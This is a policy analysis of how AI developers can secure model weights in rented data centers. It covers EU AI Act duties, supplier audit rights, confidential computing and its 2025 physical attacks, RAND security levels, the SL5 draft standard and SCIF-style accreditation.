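Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its "physical infrastructure". The duty applies to any such model on the EU market, wherever its machines are, so it covers a rented data hall in Texas as well as one in Frankfurt. The article doesn't define "adequate" or mention suppliers.

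The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. It is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Other developers have to use different means to show the European Commission that they comply.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer first sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders without state backing and insiders. The developer then adopts measures that achieve the goal. Several of the listed measures concern buildings or the people in them:

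- keeping a register of all the devices and locations where model weights are stored
- admitting only the people who need to be there to data centers, and regularly inspecting the sites for unauthorized people or devices
- encrypting weights in storage and in transit
- checking the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights
- testing network and physical security, for instance by having experts try to break in
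- bringing in independent security reviewers if the developer's own expertise is insufficient

A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This rule works better here than in most contracts because the developer must first specify which attackers it is defending against.

The Code improves on the rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which required documentation of partners' safeguards but didn't mention inspecting their sites. It still doesn't specify who must inspect a rented building. A developer might send its own staff or treat the operator's reports of self-inspections as sufficient. The Code also does little to address cooling failures and fires, because its security chapter is about theft and unauthorized access.

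A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. But a developer's obligation to protect a model can therefore end when another company releases the weights of a better one.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Some signatories also rent buildings or machines to other developers, but their commitments cover only their own models. For example, xAI has since merged with SpaceX, but xAI's commitment doesn't oblige SpaceX to protect Anthropic's weights at Colossus 1.

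The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $100 billion, the maximum would be $3 billion, six times the DORA penalty in the example above.

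### A duty without a right of entry

A developer has only the inspection rights in its contract with the supplier. Article 55 doesn't entitle it to enter the supplier's building, and the Code can't create that right because a supplier that hasn't signed the Code owes the developer nothing under it.

| | Bank using a critical service | Developer of a model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Right to inspect the supplier | The law requires the contract to grant it | Only if the developer negotiates it |
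| Reliance on certificates | Not on certificates alone over time | No specific limit |
| Shared audits | Rules allow them, and a group exists | No comparable group |
| Official inspectors in the building | Possible if the supplier is on the critical list | The rules for these models don't provide for it |
| Who faces a fine if the supplier refuses an official inspection | The supplier | Not applicable |

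Suppose a bank and an AI developer both rent from the cloud provider at Site C, and the landlord's security firm cuts its night staff. The bank can require the cloud provider to arrange a test of the guards' response, provided the bank's contract extends its audit rights to the operator. The developer can request the same test, but the provider can refuse. If someone then steals the developer's weights and escapes because of the staff cuts, the Commission can fine the developer for inadequate protection, even though the landlord's security firm made those cuts.

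Even large companies may need the law's help to secure audit rights. Deutsche Börse made progress only when its regulators insisted. This weakens one defense of the arrangement, which is that large AI developers can negotiate audits themselves because they sign contracts worth billions of dollars, whereas a small savings bank could never have persuaded Amazon to accept one.

Competition makes the problem harder for AI developers. Banks don't build cloud data centers, so Amazon loses little by showing them around. Google and Microsoft develop AI models themselves and may not want a competitor's engineers in their data centers. An independent inspector accepted by both the developer and the provider would remove much of this objection. Developers could also share an inspector, as the CCAG's members do. By Girg and Bahnemann's formula, a joint audit for four developers would take the provider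 160 units of effort instead of 400. The developers would need to keep the details of their own machines out of the shared report and get advice on competition law.

Developers with bank customers already have some leverage to negotiate audit rights with their cloud providers. If a bank uses a developer's model for a critical function, DORA requires the bank's contract to include the right to audit the developer. The developer then has a legal reason to ask its cloud provider for matching rights, and the large cloud providers have accepted such terms from banks for years.

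DORA may soon apply more directly to AI developers. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on December 2 expected specialist developers to come under financial supervision because financial firms increasingly depend on them. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also treats this as a possibility, not a decision. If the authorities designated a developer as critical, they would have to assess the physical security of its service, including its data centers, and the developer would have to answer questions about buildings it may never have visited.

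California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The law doesn't give developers a right to inspect a supplier's building either.

### Whether auditors of AI developers would reach the building

If developers can't easily inspect their suppliers, the developers' outside auditors might do it for them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use nonpublic information to verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims. These auditors would examine each company's computing hardware, digital systems and governance, and model theft is among the risks they would assess, so a rented data center fits the purpose of the audit.

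Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and examine things such as the inside of models, training processes, records of how a company allocates computing power, and governance documents. A developer can provide all of these, but it can let auditors into an operator's data center only if its contract with the operator allows it. The proposal would therefore apply to hosting facilities only through the same inspection clauses that developers already find hard to get.

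The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that level as a starting point for all leading developers, and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Even the highest level might not be enough for a rented building, because an honest developer can pass on false door logs from the operator.

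One part of the proposal would immediately help with auditing buildings. Each audit would list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and a conclusion would lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stopped being true. The assumptions could include which sites hold the weights, which company employs the guards and the guards' longest acceptable response time. If the developer moved into a new building or the landlord changed the guard firm, the conclusion would lapse, provided that somebody told the auditor.

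## Checking the machine instead of the building: confidential computing

A developer with no right to enter a data center can still check the machines inside it over the network. Confidential computing is a group of chip features that keep data encrypted while a machine works on it and produce signed evidence of what software it is running. If nobody in the building can read the weights, the developer has less need to trust the people there.

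Ordinary encryption protects weights while they are stored or sent over a network, but a machine has to decrypt them to use them. Anyone who controls its operating system can then copy them from memory. A processor with confidential computing sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and keeps its contents encrypted in memory. The cloud provider's administrators can still start and stop the machine, but they aren't supposed to be able to read the protected area. The main versions for data centers are SGX and TDX from Intel, SEV-SNP from AMD, and Confidential Compute from Nvidia.

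### Remote attestation step by step

Before it releases any weights, the developer needs proof that the distant machine really has this protection and runs the right software. The procedure for getting that proof is remote attestation. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* calls the machine under examination the attester and the outside system that examines its evidence the verifier. For model weights, the procedure could work like this:

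1. The chipmaker fixes a secret key in each processor and vouches for it with a certificate.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key on its own server elsewhere. It also records a measurement of the software it has approved. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software at all.
3. When the rented machine starts, the processor measures the software that it loads.
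4. The developer's verifier sends the machine a random number. The processor returns a signed statement, called a quote, that contains both the measurement and the number.
5. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to the chipmaker, that the chipmaker hasn't revoked the certificate, and that the measurement matches the expected value. It also checks the random number, so that nobody can pass off an old quote as a new one.
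6. If all the checks succeed, a key service sends the decryption key to the protected area, where the machine decrypts the weights.

Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a tutorial for its cloud customers, shows how to carry out the fourth and fifth steps on a real machine with a few commands. Phala's *Attestation Integration* describes the sixth, in which a key service checks the attestation before releasing keys.

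An administrator at the cloud provider might add a program that copies weights to another machine. If that program becomes part of the measured software, the measurement no longer matches the expected value, and the key service does not send the key. A technician who steals a disk gets an encrypted file.

A match proves that the software is the expected one, but not that it is safe. Some of that software comes from the cloud provider. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, points out that Google publishes the startup software for its protected machines but not the source code. A customer can confirm that the machine runs Google's version, but would have to reverse-engineer the software to learn everything it does.

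### Apple's physical checks

Apple combines attestation with physical inspection in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The service protects users' data, not model weights, but a developer could use many of the same checks for machines that hold weights.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the checks start at the factory. Apple lists the components of each server and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. The server gets a certificate only after these checks, and users' devices will not send data to a server without a valid one.

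Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) gives a clean opinion on this process for the year to April 30, 2026. People from three separate Apple teams must take part before a server can receive a certificate, and each server must pass five checks. As a SOC 3 report, it doesn't include the auditor's individual tests.

The report also has a carve-out for the colocation buildings that house some of the servers. Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC provide the physical and environmental security there, and Ernst & Young did not evaluate their controls. Apple expects these companies to review access every quarter and keep camera images for 90 days, among other things, and it reads their SOC reports once a year. So even with sealed servers and an outside observer, Apple depends on other companies' audit reports for physical security at these sites.

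In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, using Nvidia's AI chips and Intel's TDX. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google hardware involved. Apple can add entries to the ledger, but nobody can secretly remove them. The attestation relies on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised, so one vendor's failure shouldn't be enough to forge it. The announcement doesn't mention factory images, tamper switches or an outside observer for Google's machines.

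One of Apple's defenses would not protect model weights. Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker might break into a few servers, so it prevents anyone from steering a particular user's requests to them. A compromised server would then expose only a small share of all requests. But a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, and a single server or small group of servers often holds a complete copy.

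### What developers and cloud providers say about weights

According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia's first AI chip with confidential computing, the H100, dates from 2023, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all marketing confidential computing for AI by 2024. In May 2025 Google announced protected clusters of H100s for both training and running models. The timeline also lists a 2024 research attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights despite this kind of protection.

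AI developers have published less about their own use of confidential computing. In its 2024 proposals for secure infrastructure, OpenAI called for AI chips that could attest to their own integrity and keep model weights encrypted until they reached the chip. Anthropic set aside its proposed study of the subject in favor of other projects. No leading developer appears to have stated publicly that, in rented buildings, its weights run only on attested machines.

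*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on input from more than 20 people in industry, government and research to rank the areas where further progress would most improve AI security. It ranks confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth.

### The attacks of 2025

In the fall of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that defeated these protections on current server chips. All three require physical access to a server.

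| Attack | Researchers | Products affected | Reported equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and University of Birmingham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV on servers with older (DDR4) memory | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Intel SGX on servers with older (DDR4) memory | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer (DDR5) memory | Under $1,000 |

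KU Leuven gives the cost of Battering RAM, and The Hacker News (2025) gives the cost of TEE.fail and reports that the researchers used off-the-shelf electronics. TEE.fail matters most to AI developers because it works on recent machines. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that it also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the protected area of the server's main processor.

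WireTap and TEE.fail obtained keys that sign quotes and used them to forge quotes that passed the standard checks. This is worse for a developer than losing one machine's secrets, because a thief with such a key could pass off an ordinary computer as a protected server. A key service that relied on the quote alone would then send that computer the key to the weights.

The chipmakers replied that their products aren't meant to stop physical attacks. Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, and that its position hasn't changed. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

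Almost a year later, the weakness remained. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a research paper from September, attributes it to the design of current chips and explains that fixing it requires changing the memory encryption hardware. This is possible, since an earlier version of SGX for consumer PCs resisted this type of attack, but Intel dropped that version in favor of server chips that can protect more memory. The essay by Ritual's employee also concludes that no software update can repair the affected chips. A developer that fills a data center with them under a five-year lease should therefore expect the problem to last as long as the machines.

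### Why the building matters again

Confidential computing was supposed to reduce how much the developer has to trust the data center. But the chipmakers guarantee it only if nobody tampers with the machine, and the data center's own guards, locks and repair rules prevent that tampering. *Mind the Gap*, by Flashbots, a blockchain research company that runs services on protected cloud machines, points out that everyone who uses these chips in a cloud already trusts the data center operator not to attack the chips physically.

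The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson divides the problem in a similar way. It covers only the computing environment of an AI data center and leaves the perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff to a related effort.

There is a good case that the protection still helps a great deal. A thief who buys equipment for $1,000 also has to get it past the guards, open a running server, and carry out the attack without anyone noticing. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers resist such attacks better for this reason. The encryption can also work as intended against an ordinary hacker who breaks into the cloud provider's systems from another country, because that hacker has no physical access to the servers.

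Confidential computing helps least against the provider itself. A provider's management can give someone time alone with a server and tell the guards to stay away. It also controls the server's operating system, which Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) lists as a further requirement for the TEE.fail attack. An outside burglar would still have to gain that control. This weakens the case for relying on a chip's signature in the dispute over whether Anthropic's rule covered cloud providers' own executives, where the signature had looked like evidence that a provider couldn't alter.

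| Who wants the weights | Does confidential computing help? |
|---|---|
| A hacker who has taken over the provider's software from outside | Yes, this is its main purpose |
| Another tenant's technician who steals a disk | Yes, if the key is elsewhere |
| A technician who can work on an open server unobserved | Only if the building's controls prevent the tampering |
| The provider's own management | Little, if it is willing to tamper with the hardware |

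### Tying a chip to a place

A quote identifies the chip and the software but not the location. An attacker could buy a server, tamper with it at home for as long as necessary, and then present it as a machine in a guarded data center. Several schemes try to prevent this by having someone vouch for where a chip is or who owns it.

Google's public registry of its machines is already in use. A customer can search it using the processor identifier in the quote. The entry gives the machine's zone and the date when Google last issued its attestation certificates. A separate check confirms that the quote belongs to the customer's own virtual machine. Flashbots has added the lookup to its verification software but notes that it works only for Google. A zone can contain several buildings, and the entry doesn't describe the guards at any of them.

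Intel has designed a version that any company could use. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July 2026 draft by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The cloud provider or another company signs it, not Intel, and the draft warns that the statement is only as trustworthy as its signer. It lasts five years by default, and there is no built-in way to cancel an individual statement early. If the machine changes owners, Intel recommends resetting it. This gives the machine a new identity, so the old statement no longer applies to it.

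The ownership statement names an owner but no building, so it would still be valid if a cloud provider moved the server from one operator's well-guarded hall to the shared hall at Site C, the invented building from earlier examples.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a stronger technical link. It combines the processor's quote with evidence from a second security component that the infrastructure provider vouches for. If the two come from different machines, their measurements don't match. Flashbots developed the design and has a prototype on Google's cloud. The design works only if the provider gives customers access to the second component, which some providers may not want to do.

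The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies, comes closest to a facility check. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes a public registry that links each chip's identifier to a verified facility. Several members must check and sign every entry, so none can change the registry alone. According to the essay by Ritual's employee, only the simplest level of verification was working when the essay appeared. At that level, people check in person that a provider controls a given machine. Customers could not yet search the registry, and the planned level with continuous monitoring did not exist.

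| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Google's host registry | Google | The machine is Google's and belongs to a stated zone |
| Intel's ownership statement | Whoever signs it, usually the owner or cloud provider | The machine belongs to a named company |
| The *Proof of Cloud* design | The chipmaker and the infrastructure provider | The quote comes from a machine of that provider |
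| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several members, after a check in person | The machine was in a verified facility on the day of the check |

If a witness needs ten minutes to check each server in person, one witness could finish SF Compute's standard site in about 21 hours, since its 1,024 chips would fill 128 servers with eight chips each. At a site with 200,000 chips, roughly the size of Colossus 1, the same work would take one person about two years.

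A developer that rents whole machines can make its own list more cheaply. During a site visit, its staff can read the processor identifiers from the machines in its cage, and the key service can then refuse every other machine. This keeps out the server in the attacker's home, but it wouldn't stop someone who extracted the signing key from a listed machine, because the forged quotes would carry an approved identifier. The list is therefore reliable only if nobody has tampered with those machines since the visit, which the developer has to establish from the door records and the machines themselves.

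### Seals and tamper switches

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a server. The cheapest kind is a numbered sticker that tears when the lid moves. A seal doesn't stop an intruder, and it works only if someone checks it. If staff inspect the seals once a month, a thief could have four weeks to use what they took. An insider may also have access to spare stickers, so the developer should keep the list of numbers and photographs of each seal.

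A switch inside the server can raise an alarm as soon as the lid opens. Under the timely-detection rule, this moves the first alarm to the moment the attack on the hardware begins, but the guards may still be too slow. Schneier on Security reports that TEE.fail takes 3 minutes, while the essay by Ritual's employee puts it at about 15. The guard at Site C, who needs 3 minutes to respond, would arrive about 12 minutes before the attack ended by the longer estimate, but only as it was ending by the shorter one.

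The developer can gain time by automating the response. When the switch opens, the server could erase its keys, and the key service could stop accepting quotes from that machine. Both steps take seconds and don't require a guard. The cage and cameras are still necessary because an attacker could get around this by disabling the switch first or reaching the hardware without opening the lid.

Repairs make all of this harder. The example cluster of 16,000 chips had a fault about every ten hours, or 17 a week. If technicians have to open a server for a quarter of these faults, they break about four seals a week for legitimate repairs. Each time, the developer would need a repair order, a second person at the server, and an inspection before the machine goes back on the approved list. Without these checks, an attacker could wait for a fault, or cause one, and tamper with the server during the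 repair.

### Which facility checks change

Encryption makes some of the failures in the earlier cases less serious. A failed disk that ends up with a reseller is much less dangerous if it never held the weights in readable form. Shredding failed disks is still sensible, because it's cheap and a key could leak later. The developer can also worry less about the cloud provider's remote administrators and about data left behind when a lease ends.

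| Facility check | With confidential computing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction of failed disks | Less important | The disks hold only encrypted weights |
| Oversight of the provider's remote administrators | Less important | They can't normally read the protected memory |
| Power, cooling, fire protection and siting | Unchanged | Encryption doesn't keep machines running |
| Protection against theft of chips and sabotage | Unchanged | A thief can resell a chip, and a saboteur doesn't need to read anything |
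| Supervision of everyone who opens a server | More important | Physical tampering defeats the protection |
| Inspection of deliveries and returned repairs | More important | Someone may have altered the machine on the way |
| Inventory and disposal of old processors | More important | An approved machine can vouch for itself after it has left the building |

With confidential computing, a processor that leaves the building can be worth more than its resale price. If its identifier is still on the developer's approved list, whoever buys it can take their time tampering with it and then request the key to the weights. The developer therefore has to be told of every removal the same day, including warranty swaps and servers returned to the manufacturer. The operator's portal also becomes more sensitive, because a false request to move equipment could get an approved processor out of the building.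 The stolen GDS and STT GDC accounts might have allowed such a request.

Confidential computing can also prolong an outage caused by a power or cooling failure. When the machines restart, each one has to pass attestation again before it can decrypt anything. If the key service was in the same overheated hall, the developer could have thousands of working chips but no way to load the model. The developer therefore needs a second key service in another building. It must be protected at least as well as the first, because anyone who breaks into either one can get the weights without touching a server.

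## The SL5 draft standard and buildings that cannot be upgraded later

A developer that uses confidential computing still has to decide how secure its data center building must be. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to RAND's scale for this. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

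| Level | Attackers | What the data center needs |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The ordinary protection of a cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets | Guards, entry for authorized people only, a visitor log |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route in from public space, frequent searches for intruders and hidden devices, break-in tests |
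| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A separate room for the developer's machines, no phones or laptops nearby, and further approval before even two people together can get in |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous inspection of devices, protection equal to that of top-secret intelligence |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

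At SL3, RAND expects the developer or a high-end security service, not the building's owner, to run physical security. Site C, the invented city building from earlier examples, fails because the landlord's firm supplies the guards. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't isolate stored weights well enough for SL4, though a more specialized arrangement might.

SL4 also limits how much data can leave over all network connections combined, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For one terabyte of weights, that limit would be about 13 kilobits per second, and a full copy would take 20 years to send. The limit has to be part of the hardware, such as a cable that can't carry more.

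RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could achieve SL5 yet, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presents its lists of security measures as rough benchmarks, not as a standard an inspector could apply.

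### A draft for the top level

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn the top security level into requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 whose technical group has about 100 people from AI developers, government and colocation companies. Version 0.1 is dated March 2026, and the task force published it as a paper in May. The task force thanks OpenAI's head of security and Jason Clinton, who answered Habryka's complaint for Anthropic, among others, but notes that this doesn't mean they endorse the text.

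The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It assumes an attacker that has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work, and a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard is meant mainly for developers close to automating AI research. Each developer decides which of its models need this protection.

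The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, which means it adds to the existing catalog and fills in some of its blanks. For example, NIST's control PE-3(8) requires an organization to install mantraps but lets it choose where. Thiergart and colleagues require them at every entrance to and exit from the protected area.

Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft standard covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction, chip design and staff vetting. Most of the controls from existing high-security standards are planned for later versions, so a building could meet every requirement in this version and still fall short of SL5.

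### What the building needs

Every machine with network access to the protected models must be in a "Red Zone", whose walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier. The construction rules come from ICD 705, a 2010 US directive on Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where agencies handle intelligence secrets. A Red Zone has no windows unless safety codes require them, and its walls block sound. Pipes, ducts and power lines must not leave gaps in the barrier. Avoiding gaps is harder in a data center than in an office because the machines need so much power and cooling.

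Thiergart and colleagues adopt only an "applicable subset" of ICD 705. The subset depends on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. The draft doesn't specify which rules apply in each case, so two developers could build different walls and both cite the draft. A contract would have to list each rule.

Other requirements concern TEMPEST, the code name for the field that deals with signals leaking from equipment. Metal shielding keeps radio signals inside the Red Zone, and power conditioning stops an attacker from learning anything by measuring the electricity supply. Nobody may use wireless devices inside the zone. The machines that handle weights also need shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. The SL5 draft standard leaves open whether the racks need to be that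 strong.

The network inside the Red Zone has no connection to the outside world. "Weight enclaves" within the zone hold the machines that work directly with the weights. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and a physical limit on bandwidth slows anything that leaves it. Staff have to carry larger transfers on encrypted disks. The SL5 draft standard acknowledges that this could make it impractical to train one model across several data centers. It does not yet set the bandwidth limit.

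Only people with the highest of five vetting levels may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a supplier's technicians, must be escorted continuously and have their work recorded. These rules apply regardless of who employs a technician, so they don't depend on whether a supplier's staff count as insiders, a point on which Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed.

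The draft also takes its guard response times from ICD 705. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Running servers seem closer to the 5-minute case.

A fixed limit on guards' response time can give a different answer from the timely-detection rule. In the invented examples used to explain the rule, the guards at Site A need 6 minutes, so they would miss the 5-minute limit even though they arrive 3 minutes before the intruder finishes. At Site B, the intruder needs only 4 minutes, so a guard who took 4.5 minutes would meet the limit but arrive too late. A developer should therefore apply both tests.

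The draft adds little on environmental security, although availability is one of its stated goals. Its three additions to NIST's physical and environmental controls concern escorts, mantraps and leaking signals. NIST's requirements for backup power, fire protection and temperature still apply, but the draft doesn't make them stricter. The entry rules could slow an emergency repair, because in a cooling failure like the one at Aurora, every unvetted contractor in a Red Zone would need an escort.

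### What a later visit cannot establish

In 1985 the United States halted construction of its new embassy in Moscow after finding listening devices in the structure. Soviet workers had cast concrete parts away from the site, where the Americans couldn't watch them. The United States eventually removed the top two floors and had American workers build new ones. Inspecting the finished rooms would not have been enough, because the devices were inside the concrete.

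Similarly, a developer that tours a finished data center can test the doors, but it can't see inside a wall or find out who had access to the site two years earlier.

| Property | Can a later visit establish it? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guard response time | Yes, with an alarm test | Repeated tests |
| Strength of the signal shielding | Mostly, with instruments on both sides of the wall | Measurements before and after the machines arrive |
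| Gaps around pipes and cables | Only where they are visible | Inspection before the ceiling and panels close |
| Objects hidden in a wall or floor | Rarely, without opening it | Watching the work, and photographs of each open wall |
| Who built the room | No | An entry log and identity checks from the first day |
| Where the materials came from | Rarely | Purchase records, and random selection of parts on delivery |

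The checks therefore have to begin before the developer signs a lease, and preferably before the builder pours any concrete. Most developers get involved much later. Anthropic, for instance, leased Colossus 1 about two years after xAI built it.

A developer can still improve an existing building by having its own contractors build a new sealed room inside a hall. The old walls then lie outside the secure perimeter, so their history matters less. But the floor slab, power lines and cooling pipes may still be the original ones, and the machines have to be kept elsewhere during the work.

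### How US agencies approve a secure room

US agencies build their checks into the construction project. The published guidance describes roughly this sequence:

1. **Need.** NAVFAC (2022), the US Navy's construction command, explains that a Navy unit first needs "concept approval", which confirms that the need is real and that no existing SCIF could meet it.
2. **Planning team.** According to SAME (2026), the Society of American Military Engineers, the team includes an accrediting official, who will approve the room, a TEMPEST specialist, the construction agency, the future user and a site security manager. Planning starts with a risk assessment.
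3. **Construction security plan.** The site security manager usually writes it. SAME's *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* describes a plan that covers everything from workers' clearances to the source of materials. The accrediting official decides how strict site security has to be, as Adamo Security's *How to implement site security and handle common violations* points out.
4. **Oversight of the work.** Under *ICS 705-1*, one of the standards that implement ICD 705, the site security manager is responsible for all aspects of construction security. Projects outside the United States also need specially trained technicians to watch the builders if the contractors have no clearance.
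5. **Inspection and approval.** The site security manager submits the plan, a detailed checklist of the facility, a TEMPEST addendum and any requests for waivers, according to another briefing by NAVFAC (2022). The accrediting official then decides whether to approve the room.
6. **Later reviews.** An agency can withdraw its approval when a room no longer needs it. *ICS 705-2* allows a room to regain approval once under its original standards if the agency has kept it under control at the Secret level and less than a year has passed. Even then, officials review an updated file and inspect the room again.

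The sixth step is useful for data centers because it treats approval as dependent on continuous control. If a Red Zone is left open for a month between tenants, the old file is no longer a reliable description of it.

Agencies and their contractors also use SCIFs in leased office buildings. The approval covers the secure room, but the lobby, the other tenants and the landlord's guards affect the protection around it. A developer that wanted a similar secure space in a leased data center would need unusual lease terms that let it approve the builders, keep its own observer on site, and prevent the landlord from opening a wall or changing a duct without notice. An observer who arrives after the landlord has hired the builders can watch the work but has little influence over who does it.

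The task force's draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, departs from the government procedure by letting the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the facility. In the government system, the site security manager answers to a separate accrediting official. Under the draft, the person who planned the security could also approve it. The draft lists as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

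### What NIST has left for later

NIST is drafting guidance that could eventually give outside inspectors shared criteria. The draft, SP 800-239 by Guo and Tomlinson, responds to the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation produced the draft. The comment period closed on September 25, 2026.

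The draft covers only the computing environment, and NIST has left the building to a "correlative initiative". In July, NIST described the work on power and cooling systems as a separate, ongoing effort and gave no completion date. A developer that cites SP 800-239 in a lease would get useful language about networks and data storage, but no instructions for building walls. ICD 705 has detailed rules for walls, but they were written for rooms where people handle secrets, not for halls with thousands of hot machines. The task force thinks SL5 may require an updated version of ICD 705.

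### Who could do the checking

The question of who should inspect has also come up in other dangerous industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined US security rules for sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and defense contracting.

Two US cases are strong evidence against self-certification. In the early years of the health privacy law HIPAA, the government mostly relied on companies to assess themselves. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Department of Defense also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found contractors without multi-factor authentication or adequate protection for sensitive information. Many contractors now need an outside assessment before they can win a contract. These cases mostly concern computer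 security, but a company has at least as much reason to overlook a badly built wall, because repairing it costs more than changing a setting.

Mitch and colleagues outline four arrangements for AI:

| Arrangement | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | Government inspectors, who visit in person and run their own penetration tests | Needs a new law and costs the industry most |
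| Approval to sell AI to federal agencies | Outside assessors | Covers only developers that want government business |
| Certification by an industry group | Outside assessors, with a review by the group's committee | The group may set weak rules to attract members |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Mostly the developers themselves | Uneven protection across the industry |

They rate the mandatory arrangement highest for security and consider it best suited to defending against states. It would also be the closest equivalent to the accrediting official in the SCIF system. But all four arrangements are aimed at developers, so an inspector would still need the operator's consent to enter a rented building unless the law also covered operators.

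Inspection bodies also need enough staff and lasting legal authority. The number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints and incidents rose. The law behind the US security rules for chemical plants expired in 2023, and the responsible agency can no longer enforce them. A developer with a 15-year lease can't assume that its inspector will be able to keep checking the building for the whole lease.

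The chemical rules nevertheless offer a good model for judging whether sites are equivalent. They set 18 goals, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and each plant proposed its own measures for government review. Mitch and colleagues describe a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. A fence around a large part of an open campus would make little sense, but strict entry controls at the building could achieve the same goal. The same reasoning lets Site B pass without a fence. This approach requires inspectors who can judge a plan, and it doesn't work well for hidden properties of a building, because nobody can judge the inside of a wall they can't see into. A fixed rule with an observer present is easier to enforce for those properties.

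### The case against building for SL5 now

Many developers will object to the cost of shielding, mantraps and sealed walls, and an operator may struggle to find another tenant who would pay for them. The inconvenience may matter even more, since RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture.

Delay is a related problem, because developers want buildings as soon as possible. Adamo Security's *How the ICD 705 policy is helping unify SCIF/SAPF construction standards* reports that accrediting officials have too many projects to spend much time on each. Adamo works on such projects and would benefit from faster approvals, but its complaint is plausible. If AI developers joined the same queue, government projects would wait longer too.

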